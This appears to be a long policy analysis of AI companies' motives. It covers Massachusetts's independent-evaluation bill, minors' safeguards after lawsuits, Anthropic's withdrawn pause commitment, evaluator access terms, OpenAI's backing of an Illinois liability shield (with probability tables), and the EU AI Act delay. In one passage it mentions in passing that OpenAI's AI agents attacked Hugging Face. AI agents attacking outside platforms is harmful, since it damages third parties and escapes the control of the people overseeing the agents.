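Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Google and OpenAI opposed it. The Senate passed its version on 24 July, but the House version had no such provisions. In early December negotiators still hadn't agreed on a text, and the bill will die if they don't finish by 5 January (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

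OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to copy Illinois, which requires a yearly audit, mainly to check whether developers follow their own safety rules. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart every few months. He said inconsistent laws would cause confusion, and the company warned that the evaluations would slow the release of models that defend against cyberattacks.

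OpenAI argued for consistency before this bill, asking California a year earlier to avoid duplicating other governments' requirements (OpenAI, 2025). Nine days before the Senate vote, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's view that states should pass laws that mirror one another and leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. A long-held position can still be strategic, and OpenAI gives up little by supporting federal tests while Congress has passed no law that requires them. If OpenAI's objection really is to states doing this work, it should accept equally frequent and searching evaluations in a federal bill.

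Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. Two technology trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), made a similar complaint about auditors in a letter on an earlier version of the bill. The complaint has some basis in the text, because evaluations could become compulsory on 1 January 2027, but the state's attorney general would have up to a year after the law took effect to develop a plan that includes standards for evaluators. If this were Google's only objection, it would presumably ask for a later start date, so its private proposals to legislators would be useful evidence.

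Besides praising the bill, Anthropic sponsored a poll of 1,264 registered voters, MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), for release on 20 July, four days before the Senate vote. This suggests that Anthropic wanted the proposal to pass, and didn't just want credit for supporting a bill it expected to fail. But a poll is cheap for a company of Anthropic's size, so it is little evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice.

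Anthropic may also have expected the law to burden its competitors more. By October it had spent a year working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on several reviews of its risk reports, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A developer without such arrangements would have more to set up. But the evaluators' fees would be trivial beside the cost of training a frontier model, and a fixed expense of that size would hardly affect the prices that Google or OpenAI charge. Delay and embarrassing findings would matter more, and Anthropic would be exposed to both. Evaluators would have to assess whether a developer's models can automate AI research, which Anthropic's models were already speeding up, and whether the developer had redacted its risk report appropriately.

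Anthropic's draft federal bill would presumably have overridden this Massachusetts law too. That would be odd if the company badly wanted the law to last, whether to make models safer or to burden competitors, but not if it backed the law mainly to push Congress to act.

Because the three companies share an interest in avoiding regulation, that interest alone can't explain why one of them supported the bill. Differences between them might. Google has large advertising, phone and cloud computing businesses, so it has more to lose from a precedent that spreads to other products. OpenAI serves a huge number of consumers, and its AI agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so it may have expected harsher evaluations. Anthropic sells largely to businesses, some of which will pay for a supplier with a reputation for caution. Concern for safety and the commercial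 value of that reputation would both lead Anthropic to support the bill, so the comparison can't distinguish between them.

### Protections for minors before and after lawsuits

Comparing a company with itself at different dates removes some of these differences, because its products and customers usually change slowly. It can also show whether the company acted before or after it had a legal reason to. For example, two developers introduced protections for teenagers around the time that bereaved parents sued them.

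| Date | Character.AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | A 14-year-old user in Florida dies by suicide | |
| October 2024 | His mother sues, and the company announces new safeguards for minors within about a day | |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue, and within days the company announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls | |
| April 2025 | | A 16-year-old user in California dies by suicide |
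| August 2025 | | His parents sue, and the company announces plans for parental controls the same day |
| September 2025 | More families sue | The company launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | The company says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s | |

The sequence looks like fear of liability, but a lawsuit also brings news of a harm and a lot of bad publicity, so a company that cared about its users and one that cared only about its image might both act soon after being sued. The announcement dates can also mislead. New safeguards take time to design, so both companies must have begun some of this work before the lawsuits became public. They may have known that a lawsuit or a news story was coming, or planned the changes anyway. Character.AI said it had already added a pop-up message that directed users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line.

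OpenAI's response to the first Character.AI lawsuit helps separate the effect of knowing about a risk from the effect of being sued over it. The lawsuit gave OpenAI public warning in October 2024 that a chatbot might contribute to a teenager's death, but OpenAI was not the defendant. It launched parental controls eleven months later, about five weeks after it was sued itself. If concern for young users had determined the timing, we would expect OpenAI to have acted sooner, whichever company the parents had sued. The inference is only moderately strong, because Character.AI offered role-play with invented characters, and OpenAI may have believed that a general assistant carried less risk.

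Fear of liability is harder to separate from fear of bad publicity. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the Florida lawsuit to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling increased the legal risk for every chatbot company but attracted less public attention than the deaths had. A company watching mainly for legal danger might have announced protections in the following weeks, but OpenAI announced parental controls only in August. Meta changed how its chatbots talk to teenagers that month, about two weeks after Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had permitted romantic conversations with children. Bad publicity and senators' anger seem to have been enough to prompt Meta's change.

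Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors was the most expensive of these actions, since it withdrew the main product from a group that made up, by the company's account, less than 10 per cent of its users. But continuing had also become riskier. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and the day before the announcement senators had introduced a bill to ban them for minors, so the company might soon have had to end the chats anyway.

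American courts are cautious about this kind of evidence too. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence. One reason is that a company may make an improvement after an accident that was not its fault. The other is that companies might hesitate to fix a danger if the fix could lose them a lawsuit. The rule also reduces the legal risk of making improvements, so when a company that fears liability makes one, it is weaker evidence that the company cares about anything besides liability.

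A single large verdict could have ruined Character.AI, which was a small company. OpenAI could survive one, but it had far more users whose ages it didn't know. These differences could have affected how quickly each company acted and which protections it chose. Lawsuits or public pressure probably determined when both companies introduced their main protections for minors. This judgement is low-confidence because the internal schedules that would show when the work began are not public.

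### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. No court could enforce this promise, and Anthropic could amend the policy, so the main penalty for breaking it would be embarrassment. The promise also demanded little of the company at first, because its models were not yet close to the point at which it would have to stop. A company that wanted only a good reputation might have made the same promise.

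Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also argued that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, that governments had been slow to act, and that no developer could meet the strictest security standards alone. In the new policy, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a published safety plan, and kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

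Critics replied that a promise is worthless if the company withdraws it as soon as it might have to keep it. Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, worried instead that if there were no fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without setting off an alarm.

Both explanations fit the withdrawal itself, so the useful evidence is in what Anthropic does next.

| Situation | If Anthropic thinks pausing alone is useless | If it drops any commitment that becomes expensive |
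|---|---|---|
| A law would bind every developer | It supports the law even if compliance is costly | It supports the law only if compliance is cheap |
| A commitment doesn't depend on competitors | It keeps the commitment under pressure | It weakens the commitment |
| Competitors offer a joint pause with inspections | It accepts workable terms | It finds fault with the terms |
| It is clearly ahead and the danger is serious | It delays | It disputes the lead or the danger |

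Evidence on the second row came within days. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its Claude models for any lawful purpose, and threatened a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government blacklisted it. A company that abandoned every expensive commitment would probably have agreed to the demand, so the refusal is evidence against the broad version of the critics' charge.

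The refusal doesn't show that Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause, which could have cost it far more than one contract. Giving way might also have harmed the company, since employees could have resigned in protest, and the refusal won it new customers. By 2026 Anthropic also had many more investors and customers than in 2023, so pausing would have cost more even if its leaders' values hadn't changed.

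The evidence on laws that bind every developer is mixed. Anthropic backed the Massachusetts proposal, but its draft federal bill was weaker than one already before Congress. Amodei's September 2026 essay on a joint slowdown, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that others could check whether it was keeping its commitments (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). We would expect a company that objected only to pausing alone to propose something like this, but making a proposal takes little commitment. Amodei also said that Anthropic would let evaluators in without waiting for its competitors, which is a bigger commitment.

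### The terms of access for outside evaluators

A company risks little by opening its files to outsiders if it has nothing to hide, but it may risk a great deal if it expects them to find something. Granting access therefore comes close to meeting the condition for an informative action. But every restriction on access reduces the risk for a company with a secret, so an analyst needs to read the terms.

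In October Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools. It can't veto their published findings (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information. In METR's next major study, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company used a similar power to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers.

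That is plausible, because details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors, but a company hiding bad news could give the same explanation. However, METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. This would make it harder for Anthropic to suppress an alarming conclusion without anyone noticing, though readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning.

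Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. In November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI with "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

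Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. The team can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. But OpenAI can't ask the team to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and the team may explain how redactions limit its conclusions.

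Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise. Altman made that promise after Anthropic had made its own and details of the Hugging Face attack had emerged. A company that mainly wanted to match a competitor's reputation would probably make a similar promise but offer weaker terms. However, a company that valued outside scrutiny but worried about leaks might also start with a narrow pilot. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them over time. Doing so after the first pilots end would be evidence that it values scrutiny, while letting the arrangements lapse would be evidence that it was mainly concerned with reputation.

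These agreements also help to interpret OpenAI's opposition to the Massachusetts bill. The bill would entitle evaluators to all the materials they reasonably needed, at least three times a year, for as long as the law lasted. In the agreements, OpenAI agreed to invite outsiders in for fixed periods, on terms it had negotiated. It evidently doesn't reject outside evaluation altogether, but it seems to want control over how much the evaluators see. It may be concerned about security, trade secrets or lawsuits. OpenAI was defending cases brought by users' families, and its lawyers would have good reason to keep outsiders from reading and writing about employees' conversations.

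Anthropic had commercial reasons for being more open. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and independent evaluators may have reassured investors. Both companies had also pledged under a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so only access beyond that pledge is good evidence of either company's motives.

Gyges argues that METR is no real check on Anthropic, because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Ending it would be embarrassing, which constrains Anthropic a little, but so did the promise to pause. METR's work at both Anthropic and OpenAI partly addresses the worry about social ties. If METR criticises OpenAI but not Anthropic on the same evidence, readers will have grounds to suspect favouritism, though its assignments at the two companies differ enough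 to make this comparison difficult.

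## Liability avoidance tested: OpenAI and the Illinois liability shield

Months before it announced its agreements with evaluators, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that dealt almost entirely with lawsuits. After critics objected, OpenAI said it did not support the part of the bill that would have protected it. At least four explanations fit these events. The most obvious is that OpenAI wanted the protection and gave it up when the public noticed.

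### From SB 3444 to SB 315

On 4 February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. It concerns only "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal by human standards with no meaningful human involvement.

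Developers could have been liable for such a disaster only if they had caused it "intentionally or recklessly". To qualify for this protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. Lawsuits over accidents usually allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Recklessness is harder to prove, because it generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. If a developer's careless testing missed a flaw that helped a terrorist build a weapon, the victims would have had no claim against the developer. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that the law typically ignores a company's state of mind when the activity is highly dangerous.

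A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. The Act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

Caitlin Niedermeyer, of OpenAI's global affairs team, testified for the bill. She argued against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and said that state laws can work if they lead towards harmonisation with federal ones (PPC Land, 2026). Wired reported OpenAI's support on 9 April. A spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (statement reproduced in Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

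Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It backed SB 3261, which would have made developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. By 14 April Cunningham had written to Politico that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief.

In mid-May Niedermeyer sent the Illinois Senate written testimony, which Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," she wrote. She said OpenAI had supported the bill for its contribution to a coordinated approach to safety and had been "silent" on the safe harbour, which some people had taken as an endorsement.

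OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which had no such shield. SB 3444 never reached a vote, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. The law requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

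### Four explanations and their predictions

All four explanations have to account for OpenAI's support for a bill with a shield in it. They differ over what the company would have done if the shield had not been there:

- **It sought the shield.** OpenAI wanted protection from lawsuits and would not have backed the bill without it.
- **It sought uniform rules.** OpenAI wanted states to accept European or federal safety commitments in place of their own requirements. It knew about the shield and may have liked it, but would have backed the bill anyway.
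- **It was bargaining.** OpenAI wanted the shield in the bill mainly so that it could give it up in return for something else.
- **It misjudged the provision.** The staff who backed the bill didn't realise how much liability the shield removed, and would have objected if they had.

The last explanation is about the law, not public relations. A company with any of the other three aims could also have underestimated how angry people would be.

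If OpenAI sought the shield, we would expect it to have asked for similar protection before, and its staff or lobbyists to have put the clause in the bill. If it sought uniform rules, we would expect it to have asked for them with and without a shield, and to have kept asking after the shield had failed. If it was bargaining, we would expect it to have defended the shield at first, because giving up the shield would gain it little if nobody thought it wanted the shield, and to have received something in exchange. If it had misjudged the clause, we would expect it to have corrected itself soon after reporters explained the clause.

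### A bill with little in it besides the shield

OpenAI's explanation would be easier to believe if the shield had been one clause in a long safety bill, but SB 3444 contains little else. It would not have required any developer to publish anything. The rules for protocols and reports are conditions for getting the shield, and a developer that ignored them would have broken no law and would have remained open to lawsuits, as it was already. The only conduct the bill expressly prohibits is making false statements to the state about a federal agreement. A company that wanted uniform safety duties therefore had little reason to choose this bill.

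One clause would have ended the protection as soon as federal rules overlapped with the Act, even if those rules contained no shield of their own. A company that wanted a stopgap until Congress acted might have asked for such a clause, but one that wanted lasting protection from lawsuits would hardly have done so.

The bill's contents are evidence about OpenAI only if OpenAI influenced them. The day after a hearing on 9 April, Cutinello (2026) reported in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* that the bill "is an initiative of OpenAI". Transformer attributes the same words to Cunningham. In a state legislature, the phrase usually means that an organisation asked a legislator to introduce a bill. Cunningham had some reason to credit OpenAI once people began attacking the bill, but Cutinello stated it as fact in a routine account of the hearing. OpenAI probably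 did ask for the bill. It could still have asked for a bill about harmonisation and received one with a liability shield, since sponsors and their staff often change what lobbyists propose.

The official records of the hearing can't establish OpenAI's reason for its position on the bill. Cunningham chaired the hearing, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details* (2026) lists 47 bills for discussion. Illinois also lets people file witness slips stating whether they support or oppose a bill, but a slip from OpenAI would only confirm its position, which nobody disputes.

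### OpenAI's earlier requests

In March 2025, Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan (Lehane, 2025). He suggested that developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government should get "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on the security of frontier models. He also complained that "some state-based liability regimes" created uncertainty. SB 3444 offered a very similar exchange, in which a developer could get protection from liability by signing a federal testing agreement. Since OpenAI had proposed such an exchange a year earlier, its staff are unlikely to have missed it in the bill.

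The request is weaker evidence that OpenAI wanted immunity from injured people's lawsuits, because "liability protections" might have meant mainly an escape from state regulators. Lehane explained the idea in an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025), saying the incentive for companies should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

In August 2025, Lehane wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked the state to treat a developer as complying with its rules if the developer had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 3444 contains the same two routes. This makes it more likely that OpenAI supplied that part of the bill, but Lehane did not ask for a liability shield. He mentioned liability only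 to warn that a liability regime could push smaller developers out of California.

The two documents support different explanations. The request to Washington fits a company that wanted a liability shield, and the letter to California fits a company that cared more about uniform rules. A company that wanted both might have left the shield out of the California letter because the shield had no chance there.

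### Lawsuits that the shield would not have stopped

At the April hearing, Scott Wisor of the campaign group Secure AI Project said that at least seven families had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide. In May, the family of a school shooting victim sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the gunman on using firearms and timing. These cases could be OpenAI's reason for wanting a shield, but they don't establish that on their own.

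SB 3444 would not have protected OpenAI from any of these lawsuits, so a company worried about them would have asked for a different law. A suicide falls far short of the bill's threshold of 100 deaths. The school shooting lawsuit involves a human gunman with ordinary firearms, not a model acting alone or one of the weapons the bill lists.

OpenAI might still have feared a single enormous lawsuit after a future catastrophe, which the shield was meant to guard against. But OpenAI and every other large developer would have had that reason to want the shield whether or not any family had sued. The pending lawsuits therefore do little to distinguish between the four explanations (the likelihood ratio is about 1).

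Anthropic had the same interest and opposed the bill, so that interest alone was not enough to make a developer support it. However, Anthropic risked little by opposing the bill, because experts already thought it unlikely to pass. SB 3261, the alternative that Anthropic backed, may also have burdened it little. According to Munis, SB 3261 would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18, and *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company negotiated its way out of a Californian law on children and chatbots for that reason. Liability for harm to children would probably have cost OpenAI much more. Anthropic's conduct in Illinois is therefore consistent with concern for safety, with a wish to look better than OpenAI, and with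 a wish to burden OpenAI.

### What OpenAI's silence could mean

Niedermeyer's claim that OpenAI was silent about the shield matches the remarks reporters quoted from her in April, which were about patchworks and harmonisation. OpenAI's statement to Wired didn't mention the shield either, although Wired was writing about it.

Protection from lawsuits over mass deaths is hard to defend in public, so a company that wanted the shield had good reason to keep quiet about it, while one that wanted uniform rules would naturally have talked about those. OpenAI's silence fits the bargaining explanation less well, because the company did nothing to get more in return for its concession.

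A few months later, OpenAI helped to negotiate SB 1119, a bill that makes chatbot companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including content about self-harm. Newsom signed it in September. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the Californian teenager whose parents had sued OpenAI. In its letter of support, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), OpenAI praises age checks, independent audits and parental controls, but doesn't mention liability. If OpenAI's silence about the shield proves that it wanted a shield, its silence about liability should prove that it wanted liability. More probably, OpenAI's staff write about the parts of a bill that they find easy to praise.

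OpenAI's support for Adam's Law is weak evidence that it had stopped worrying about lawsuits. It sent the governor its letter of support late in the bill's passage, when opposing the bill would have been embarrassing and probably useless.

OpenAI's delay in disowning the Illinois shield is more informative than its silence. Reporters described the shield in detail on 9 April, and other outlets soon quoted law professors attacking it. OpenAI spoke to several of those outlets but took about five weeks to tell the Senate that it didn't support the clause. If staff had merely misunderstood the bill, they could have corrected the mistake in a sentence. Large companies can take weeks to approve even a short statement, but the delay still counts against misjudgement as the explanation.

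### The reversal under pressure

By May, OpenAI had little to gain from defending the shield. The shield's sponsor had already said it would probably be dropped. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", and Wisor said that 90 per cent of Illinois residents polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability.

OpenAI's reversal is probable under all four explanations, so it hardly helps to choose between them. If the company had wanted the shield, it would have abandoned it once it was unlikely to pass. If it had wanted uniform rules, it would have dropped a clause that was discrediting harmonisation. If it had been bargaining, it would have made its planned concession. If its staff had misread the bill, they would have admitted the mistake, at least in part. The reversal therefore shows OpenAI's strategic position in May, not what it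 had wanted in February. Disowning the shield while it still had a good chance of passing would have been much stronger evidence that OpenAI did not want it.

The endorsement of SB 315 has a similar weakness. The law gives injured people no new right to sue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a company that feared lawsuits could support it fairly comfortably. Such a company might still have worried that plaintiffs would use the audit reports, which developers must publish in redacted form, so the endorsement is slight evidence against a strong fear of lawsuits.

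OpenAI's reasons for supporting SB 315 fit the second explanation better. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, told Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*, that laws in Illinois, California and New York were creating "a de facto nationwide approach". The company was still promoting "compatible" state laws in August, according to Willing (2026), in *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*, and it opposed the Massachusetts proposal partly because it differed from the Illinois law. OpenAI had asked for uniformity before the shield existed and kept asking after the shield failed. It is therefore very plausible that OpenAI really wants uniform rules, but this doesn't show that it backed SB 3444 for that reason, because it could also have wanted protection from liability.

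The bargaining explanation has some support. A reader commenting on *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), a post on an Illinois politics blog, thought technology magazines were unfamiliar with the practice of filing a bill with "best-case-scenario language" to leave room for negotiation. Other bills at the April hearing would have increased developers' liability, so OpenAI had something to bargain against.

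OpenAI may also have gained something from the closed-door talks that produced SB 315, in which lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic took part. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told Moore that she had set aside a stricter bill, with child-protection duties, because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the talks. Bereaved families were suing OpenAI, so it had an obvious interest in avoiding those duties. But concluding from this that OpenAI drew the red lines, or traded the shield for them, would mean inferring the motive from the benefit. Moore doesn't report who drew them, and by then Cunningham had more or less given up the shield without getting anything in return.

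### The case in numbers

The probabilities below are illustrative guesses, combined as in the late safety report example. Hindsight may have affected them, so the exact figures matter less than what happens when they change.

| | Sought the shield | Sought uniform rules | Was bargaining | Misjudged the provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| In 2025 OpenAI asked Washington for liability protection, but not California | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
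| The sponsor called the bill an initiative of OpenAI | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The bill did little except provide the shield | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| OpenAI argued publicly for uniform rules and not for the shield | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| It took five weeks to disown the shield | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| It disowned the shield after criticism | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It kept pressing for matching state laws | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
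| Final probability | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

On these figures, it is slightly more likely than not that OpenAI sought the shield. Reasonable people could disagree about most of these probabilities, and some of those disagreements would change which explanation is most likely.

| Change | Sought the shield | Sought uniform rules | Was bargaining | Misjudged the provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
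| None | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI had no say in the shield, so the bill's contents are equally probable in every column | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| A company that wanted the shield would usually have argued for it openly (0.2 instead of 0.6) | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| A company that wanted uniform rules would have disowned the shield sooner (0.2 instead of 0.5) | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
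| A company that wanted the shield would have fought longer for it (0.6 instead of 0.8) | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Uniform rules start at 1/2 and each rival at 1/6 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Across the five variations, the probability that OpenAI sought the shield ranges from 0.28 to 0.64, and uniform rules become the leading explanation in three of them. The probability of misjudgement never rises above 0.05, because several separate facts count against it and changing one leaves the others in place.

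### The drafts that would help most

Much depends on who put the shield in the bill, so the most useful documents would be the successive drafts of SB 3444 and the emails between OpenAI's lobbyists and Cunningham's office. Suppose the probability that these documents would show OpenAI proposing the shield is 0.9 if it sought the shield or was bargaining, 0.3 if it sought uniform rules and 0.1 if it misjudged the provision. If they showed this, the probability that OpenAI sought the shield would rise from 0.54 to 0.67, and the probability that it sought uniform rules would fall to 0.10. If they showed that Cunningham's staff had added the clause unprompted, the probability that OpenAI sought the shield would fall to 0.20. It should fall further, because the bill's contents would then be poor evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

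The drafts would not show whether OpenAI wanted the shield or planned to trade it away, since it would have asked for it in either case. To find out, a researcher would need OpenAI's instructions to its lobbyists, especially any list of what they could concede. Illinois's freedom of information law exempts legislators' records about preparing bills, so the drafts and instructions will probably become public only if someone involved releases them or a court orders OpenAI to.

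### Judgement

In the vocabulary that American intelligence analysts use, the main finding is:

There is a roughly even chance that OpenAI would not have backed SB 3444 without its liability shield.

Confidence in this judgement is low because nobody outside the negotiations knows who wrote the shield, and because a plausible change to a single probability would change which explanation is most likely.

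A safer, narrower judgement is that the OpenAI staff who backed the bill very likely understood that it would limit the company's liability. Confidence in this judgement is moderate. The bill is short, the shield is its main provision, and OpenAI had proposed a similar exchange to the White House a year before. A journalist could therefore write that OpenAI knowingly supported a bill that would have protected it from lawsuits, but not that it supported the bill for that reason.

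## Regulatory delay tested: postponed rules in Europe and blocked rules in the United States

SB 3444 never came to a vote, so OpenAI's support for it raised a question about motive but hardly any about influence. In Europe, companies asked for a delay, and the European Union (EU) then postponed the strictest part of its AI Act by 12 to 16 months. Concluding that AI developers caused the delay in order to escape the rules requires knowing who asked for it, why they asked and whether their requests made a difference.

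### What the EU postponed

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its parts take effect at different times. The most demanding duties concern *high-risk* systems, which can be standalone, such as software that sorts job applicants, or built into products like medical devices and lifts. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, approved a revised version in June 2026. It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. The table gives the dates in the final text, *Regulation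 (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026).

| Duties | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

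As of December 2026, the postponement is law, and neither set of high-risk duties has begun. Lawmakers also used the regulation to tighten the Act by banning systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

### Who asked for more time

The best-known request for delay is an open letter of 3 July 2025 from more than forty European executives. SpaceDaily lists Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral among the companies behind it. According to Silicon Canals, the executives asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

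Others made similar requests when the Commission consulted on the Omnibus that autumn. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), an analysis by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, quotes several of the replies. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, wanted the Act delayed until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance or technical standards were available. DIGITALEUROPE, another technology association, asked for the same interval after the standards for high-risk systems. Meta wanted the EU to pause both implementation and enforcement.

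Companies outside the technology industry also wanted a delay. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the financial markets association AFME, called it the highest priority. Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025), which represent telecoms companies, asked lawmakers to simplify the new deadlines and adopt them quickly. Some governments wanted a delay too. Poland drafted proposals in 2025 that included postponing parts of the AI Act, according to Pinsent Masons. In written comments published by the Council of the EU, one member state said that "a targeted extension of deadlines" should remain the main objective.

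Frontier developers asked for different things. Mistral and Meta wanted a pause. According to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*, OpenAI urged the EU to "reset and rethink" its approach to regulating AI, which could mean a delay, a rewrite or neither. Anthropic announced it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and said the Act could help innovation if thoughtfully implemented. Google belongs to CCIA, but an association's request is weak evidence of what any one member wants. The campaign groups quote Google directly on data protection and on the use of sensitive data to detect bias, but not on the delay.

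The delay also helped frontier developers less than many other firms. The high-risk duties fall mainly on companies that supply AI for a particular use, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. A company that only trains general-purpose models is affected more by the rules for those models, and the EU did not change their start date. In its letter, Mistral had asked the EU to pause those rules too.

Meeting records add little evidence. *Article by article* reports that Meta met four far-right members of the European Parliament in the week of 8 December 2025, and that most of the register entries mention the Digital Omnibus. But the Omnibus also covered the use of personal data to train AI, which matters a great deal to Meta, and a subject line in a register can't show whether anyone discussed the AI Act's deadlines.

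### Time, certainty or weaker rules

Companies could have wanted a delay because they needed time to comply, wanted to know when the rules would start, or hoped the rules would be weaker by the time they took effect. A request for delay fits all three motives, so the evidence that distinguishes them has to come from the terms the companies asked for.

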